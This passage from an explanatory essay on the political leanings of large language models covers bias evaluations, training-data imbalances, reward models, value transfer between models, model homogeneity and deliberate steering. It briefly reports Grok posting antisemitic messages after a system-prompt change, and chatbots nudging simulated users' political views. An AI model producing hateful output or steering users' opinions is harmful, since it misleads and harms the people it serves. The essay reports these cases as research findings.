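A model can be even-handed in this sense and still have a leaning. It could write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, yet argue for the tax whenever a user asks about it without taking a side. In the Swedish study, every model wrote for or against a proposal when told to, including Grok, whose default texts differed clearly from the others'. Anthropic's test measures whether conservatives and liberals get equally good help, but it doesn't measure what the questionnaires measure.

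OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with open-ended questions meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The questions on each topic ranged from liberal to conservative in tone. The grader checked answers for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and presenting a political opinion as the model's own. Even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero for bias. MediaPost reports that GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o.

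Most of these kinds of bias can run in either direction, because a chatbot can inflame a conservative's anger as well as a liberal's. The score therefore shows how often a model takes sides, but not which side it takes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI did find that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference was smaller in GPT-5.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If only one response in a thousand were about politics, up to a tenth of the political ones could show bias without exceeding that figure. The estimate is a fair measure of how rarely a typical user meets a biased answer, but not of how ChatGPT answers political questions.

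### When the chatbot knows the user

All of these tests start with no information about the user, but many chatbots now remember earlier conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters. The researchers then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers shifted with the politics those statements implied. Its answers without any information about the user were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

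Törnberg and Schimmel found the same pattern when they introduced the asker as a conservative or a progressive, but here the cue came from earlier remarks on unrelated topics. A conservative who uses ChatGPT regularly may therefore see less of the default leaning than a researcher who opens a new account.

Longer conversations seem to moderate users at both extremes. Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* summarises a *Financial Times* analysis in which chatbots discussed 61 topics from an American election survey with simulated users. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek drew users towards centre-left positions, and Grok drew them towards the centre-right by a similar amount. With the first three, most users moved slightly left, but those who started on the far left moved back towards the centre. The effect persisted when the chatbots knew the user's politics, so any tendency to flatter users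 did not cancel it out. Real users may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, whose survey answers already differ from those of the people they imitate.

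## Why models from different makers might lean the same way

GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek come from three companies in two countries, yet all three drew users towards the centre-left in the *Financial Times* simulation. Researchers have proposed four shared causes that would make this leaning systemic: developers pretrain on similar web text, tune their models with similar human ratings, write similar rules about polite and harmless answers, and train new models on the output of older ones.

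### Web text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, chose three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose pretraining data do not overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training sets and had language models sort them into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six:

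| Training set | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Post-training, OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

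The classifiers missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents when checked against human labels, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on which news outlets appeared in the pretraining data, also showed a left-leaning imbalance.

The researchers then scored documents and models for support or opposition on eight policy areas, such as welfare and migration. The four pretraining sets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, and the models correlated with their training data at 0.88. These figures are weaker evidence of a close match than they look, because some of the eight policies are left-wing and others right-wing. Suppose a training set and a model both support four left-wing policies and oppose four right-wing ones. The training set's positions are strong (0.8) on two policies of each kind and mild (0.4) on the other two, while the model's are the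 reverse. Their scores for support and opposition correlate at 0.80, but if the same positions are scored by how far left they are, the correlation is −1. A high correlation may therefore mean only that the data and the model both lean left.

The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions on the eight policies, though less strongly, so its leaning did not begin in post-training. Pythia fits this pattern less well. It showed no clear leaning on four of the eight policies and leaned slightly toward restricting migration.

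The web text also leans left less strongly than many chatbots do. About 64 per cent of the partisan documents in Dolma 3 lean left, whereas Llama 3.3 took the left-wing side about 96 per cent of the time, judging by its economic score in the audit by Löhr and colleagues. A model can turn a modest majority into near unanimity by always giving its most probable answer, but post-training could also account for the difference.

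### Before and after post-training

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions can test whether post-training contributes to the lean. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier studies, mostly about American politics, found that the post-trained versions lean further left. But base models are poor at answering questions. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), an OLMo base model answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, which would make it look centrist on a questionnaire balanced between left- and right-leaning statements.

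Post-training also makes models less likely to take sides. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) found a similar change between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B when they completed 84 unfinished sentences. The base model wrote that abortion access should be a right, but also that public health insurance for all would be a disaster. The post-trained version listed arguments for and against. Tam also found a direction inside the model that separates Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. Post-training cut the spread of the 84 prompts along that direction by more than two-thirds but did not remove the direction.

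Tam suggests that the left-wing scores in other studies may come from tests that force a model to choose. Forcing a choice explains why a balanced model gives an answer, but not why the answer is so often left-wing. It also can't explain why some chatbots gave one-sided arguments in the *Washington Post*'s test, where they were free to present both sides.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and tracked how their stances changed. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

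The largest changes came in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and their direction depended on the examples. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model learned from Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Among the relevant examples, 72 per cent of those in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

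The next training stage uses pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Bhatia and colleagues report that this stage changed the models' stances very little, because the preferred and rejected answers in popular datasets usually differ in style rather than position. Their figures for one dataset show a little more change. Across three training methods and three topics (abortion, immigration and climate change), the share of supportive answers rose in all nine cases, by between 1 and 27 points, and in seven it rose relative to the share of opposing answers. Training on these labels may therefore make models modestly more progressive, although a general shift from neutral answers to agreement would produce much the same figures.

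*Do LLMs Have Values?* found that post-training narrowed the range of values each model expressed, but moved the centre of that range in different directions for different models.

### What reward models bring with them

Developers train reward models to predict which answers people will like, so if human raters prefer progressive answers, the models should pick up that preference. Fulay and colleagues tested three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-wing statements higher scores on average. The largest leaned most strongly, though the three also differed in their training data. The left-wing leaning reversed on taxation, both in these models and in the ones Fulay and colleagues had trained only on facts.

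The lean may come from pretraining rather than from the raters, because a reward model starts out as a language model and can keep what it learned in pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed this with ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They recorded the models' scores for every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models gave them to words about individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom".

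The researchers then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical preference data. The gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. It took about 100,000 comparisons to shrink the gap substantially, and even then a similar gap remained between Qwen and the other two.

These differences concern communal and individual values rather than left and right, but they may explain why Fulay and colleagues' fact-trained reward models leaned left. Those models started from Pythia, whose training data contained 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. This explanation is uncertain because Pythia's own leaning was weak. Christian and colleagues' result also limits how much web text can explain, since Llama and Gemma favored different values after pretraining.

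### Written rules

Many developers aim to make their models helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these aims rest on assumptions that overlap heavily with left-wing principles. If so, a developer could remove a model's left-wing leaning only by giving up some of these aims.

The argument is plausible for topics such as discrimination, and it is consistent with conservatives giving more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. It is less plausible for economic policy, because a rule against harm doesn't settle whether a minimum wage does more harm than good. "Inevitable" also seems too strong, because a model can give a balanced answer without being dishonest or harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always presented both sides in the *Washington Post*'s test.

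The argument is also untested. A direct test would post-train copies of one base model under different written rules and compare their politics.

### Learning from other models

According to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), developers already train on the output of strong competing models. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 became more neutral on immigration. But Alpaca's examples, which also came from an OpenAI model, made Llama more supportive, so training on data from the same source doesn't guarantee the same leaning.

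Values can also spread through text unrelated to them. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave "teacher" models particular preferences by training them on opinion data. They then trained three "student" models on the teachers' answers to other tasks, such as school mathematics. The students' training data contained no opinion questions, yet all three leaned toward the teachers' preferences on average.

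The preferences also spread through a general-knowledge test on which the teachers chose each answer letter about equally often, which suggests that the students did not simply copy a habit of choosing a particular option. If commercial models behave the same way, a company could give its model a competitor's leaning while trying only to improve the model's arithmetic.

### How alike the models are

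Models from different companies also agree on matters that no company would have reason to decide. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) ran 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each on 105 models from more than 20 developers. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers to the tree prompt, and "serendipity" made up 46 per cent when the models were asked for any word. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

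This makes it more plausible that models could share a political leaning nobody intended. It doesn't show that they all copy the most common words on the web, because the answer most models gave was also the most common word in general use, out of all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. In three open models with published training stages, supervised fine-tuning moved the models towards the shared answers more than any other single stage.

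Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that fine-tuning only brings out preferences the base model already has. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt this comparison, and compared time to a river in 48 per cent of its answers. But five to seven copies of an equally implausible example were enough to change its answers. This result helps reconcile the study with *Value Drifts*, where the fine-tuning data contained many examples with a similar stance.

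Measures of similarity can also overstate how alike models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took the 50 most similar answers to each open-ended question and found that they came from about eight different models on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) replied that 20 to 32 per cent of answer pairs with different ideas pass the earlier study's threshold for similarity. Parikh avoids this problem by counting only exact matches.

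The most striking similarity in values comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which five American and five Chinese models responded to 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The models chose among actions that each represented one of Schwartz's ten values. How often they chose each value correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

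Part of this contrast arises because each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so chance affected a person's profile about twelve times as much. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average. The models share a profile on this test, but it nearly matches the typical American participant's, so it is not evidence of a distinctive leaning.

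### Why twenty models are not twenty cases

Suppose that 20 models all lean left. If each had been equally likely to lean either way, independently of the rest, the odds against this would be about a million to one. If their leanings had come from only two independent sources, the odds would be three to one.

Real models are somewhere in between. Let the models' leanings vary with variance *V*, and let any two of them have correlation *r*. The average of *n* independent leanings has variance *V*/*n*, while the average of *n* correlated ones has variance *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The correlated models therefore pin down the average only as well as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent models would. The values of *r* in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

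| Correlation | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, testing 80 more models after the first 20 adds almost nothing.

Researchers have measured high correlations between models' errors on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that level, three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models estimating unknown quantities correlated at 0.59, so 30 models count as 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar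 errors, even when the models came from different companies. The correlation for political leanings could be higher or lower than any of these.

Occasionally, two models with different names should be counted as one. Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including two from Russia, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, that gave identical answers on all 214 scenarios with usable results. The researchers therefore count 19 models.

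The effective number of independent models matters for predicting how a model built from different data with different methods would lean, because 20 similar models provide little evidence about that. A user who only wants to know whether today's chatbots lean left doesn't need it and can count the chatbots that do, whatever made them alike.

### Changing the leaning

Further training can change the leaning, even if models share it for common reasons. Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and trained models to prefer one of them. When they used direct preference optimisation, a common training method, to reward support for immigration, the share of supportive answers rose by 53 percentage points. When they used it to reward opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, which penalises departures from the starting model,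 hardly changed the answers.

Training on partisan writing can also shift a model's leaning. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on material from left-wing magazines such as *The New Yorker* and from right-wing ones such as *National Review*, and the resulting models moved left and right respectively. Such training can have side effects. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which partisan training made models worse at detecting misinformation, and Ceron and colleagues cite work in which changing a model's leaning in one language also changed it in others.

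xAI has shown that a company can do this to a commercial product. In July 2025, after Elon Musk had complained about Grok's answers, the company added a line to its system prompt telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X, and xAI removed the line. In the *New York Times* test, xAI's updates had moved many of Grok's answers to the right but others to the left. A system prompt can thus change a model's politics overnight, but not very precisely.

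The US government also put pressure on developers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. It doesn't apply to what companies sell to the public. One way for a developer to comply is to disclose its system prompts or evaluations.

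OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within four months of the order. The timing suggests they were responding to it, but both also had customers to reassure. Meta had acted before the order. When it released Llama 4 that spring, it said leading models "historically have leaned left", as *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* reports. These efforts had mixed results. In Löhr and colleagues' audit, Llama 4 Scout was less libertarian than Llama 3.3 but had the same economic score. About a year after the order, most of GPT-5.5's answers in the *Washington Post*'s test were still one-sidedly left-leaning.

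### What an outlier shows

Grok leans differently from other models because xAI deliberately changed it. This supports the idea that the others lean the same way because most developers make similar choices, since a developer that chooses differently should then get a different result. Grok would be evidence against that explanation if xAI had built it in the usual way and it had still come out on the right.

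Even after the changes, Grok still leaned left overall in the *Washington Post*'s test, and Gab's Arya often did too. A company that wants a right-wing chatbot apparently has to work against what its model has already learned.

Unplanned outliers are harder to explain. In the comparison by Peng, Yang and colleagues, several models leaned towards the Republicans, including Google's Gemma 2 27B, and there is no sign that Google intended this. Those models' scores are not very reliable, but if even a few are right, the shared causes make a left-wing leaning likely rather than certain.

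The shared causes also seem to make models more alike on some subjects than on others. Buyl and colleagues found that models from different countries portray political figures differently. Cooperation in economic games varies widely even among one company's models. Web text and example answers are full of opinions about abortion and immigration, but they probably contain far fewer examples of how an AI should divide $100.
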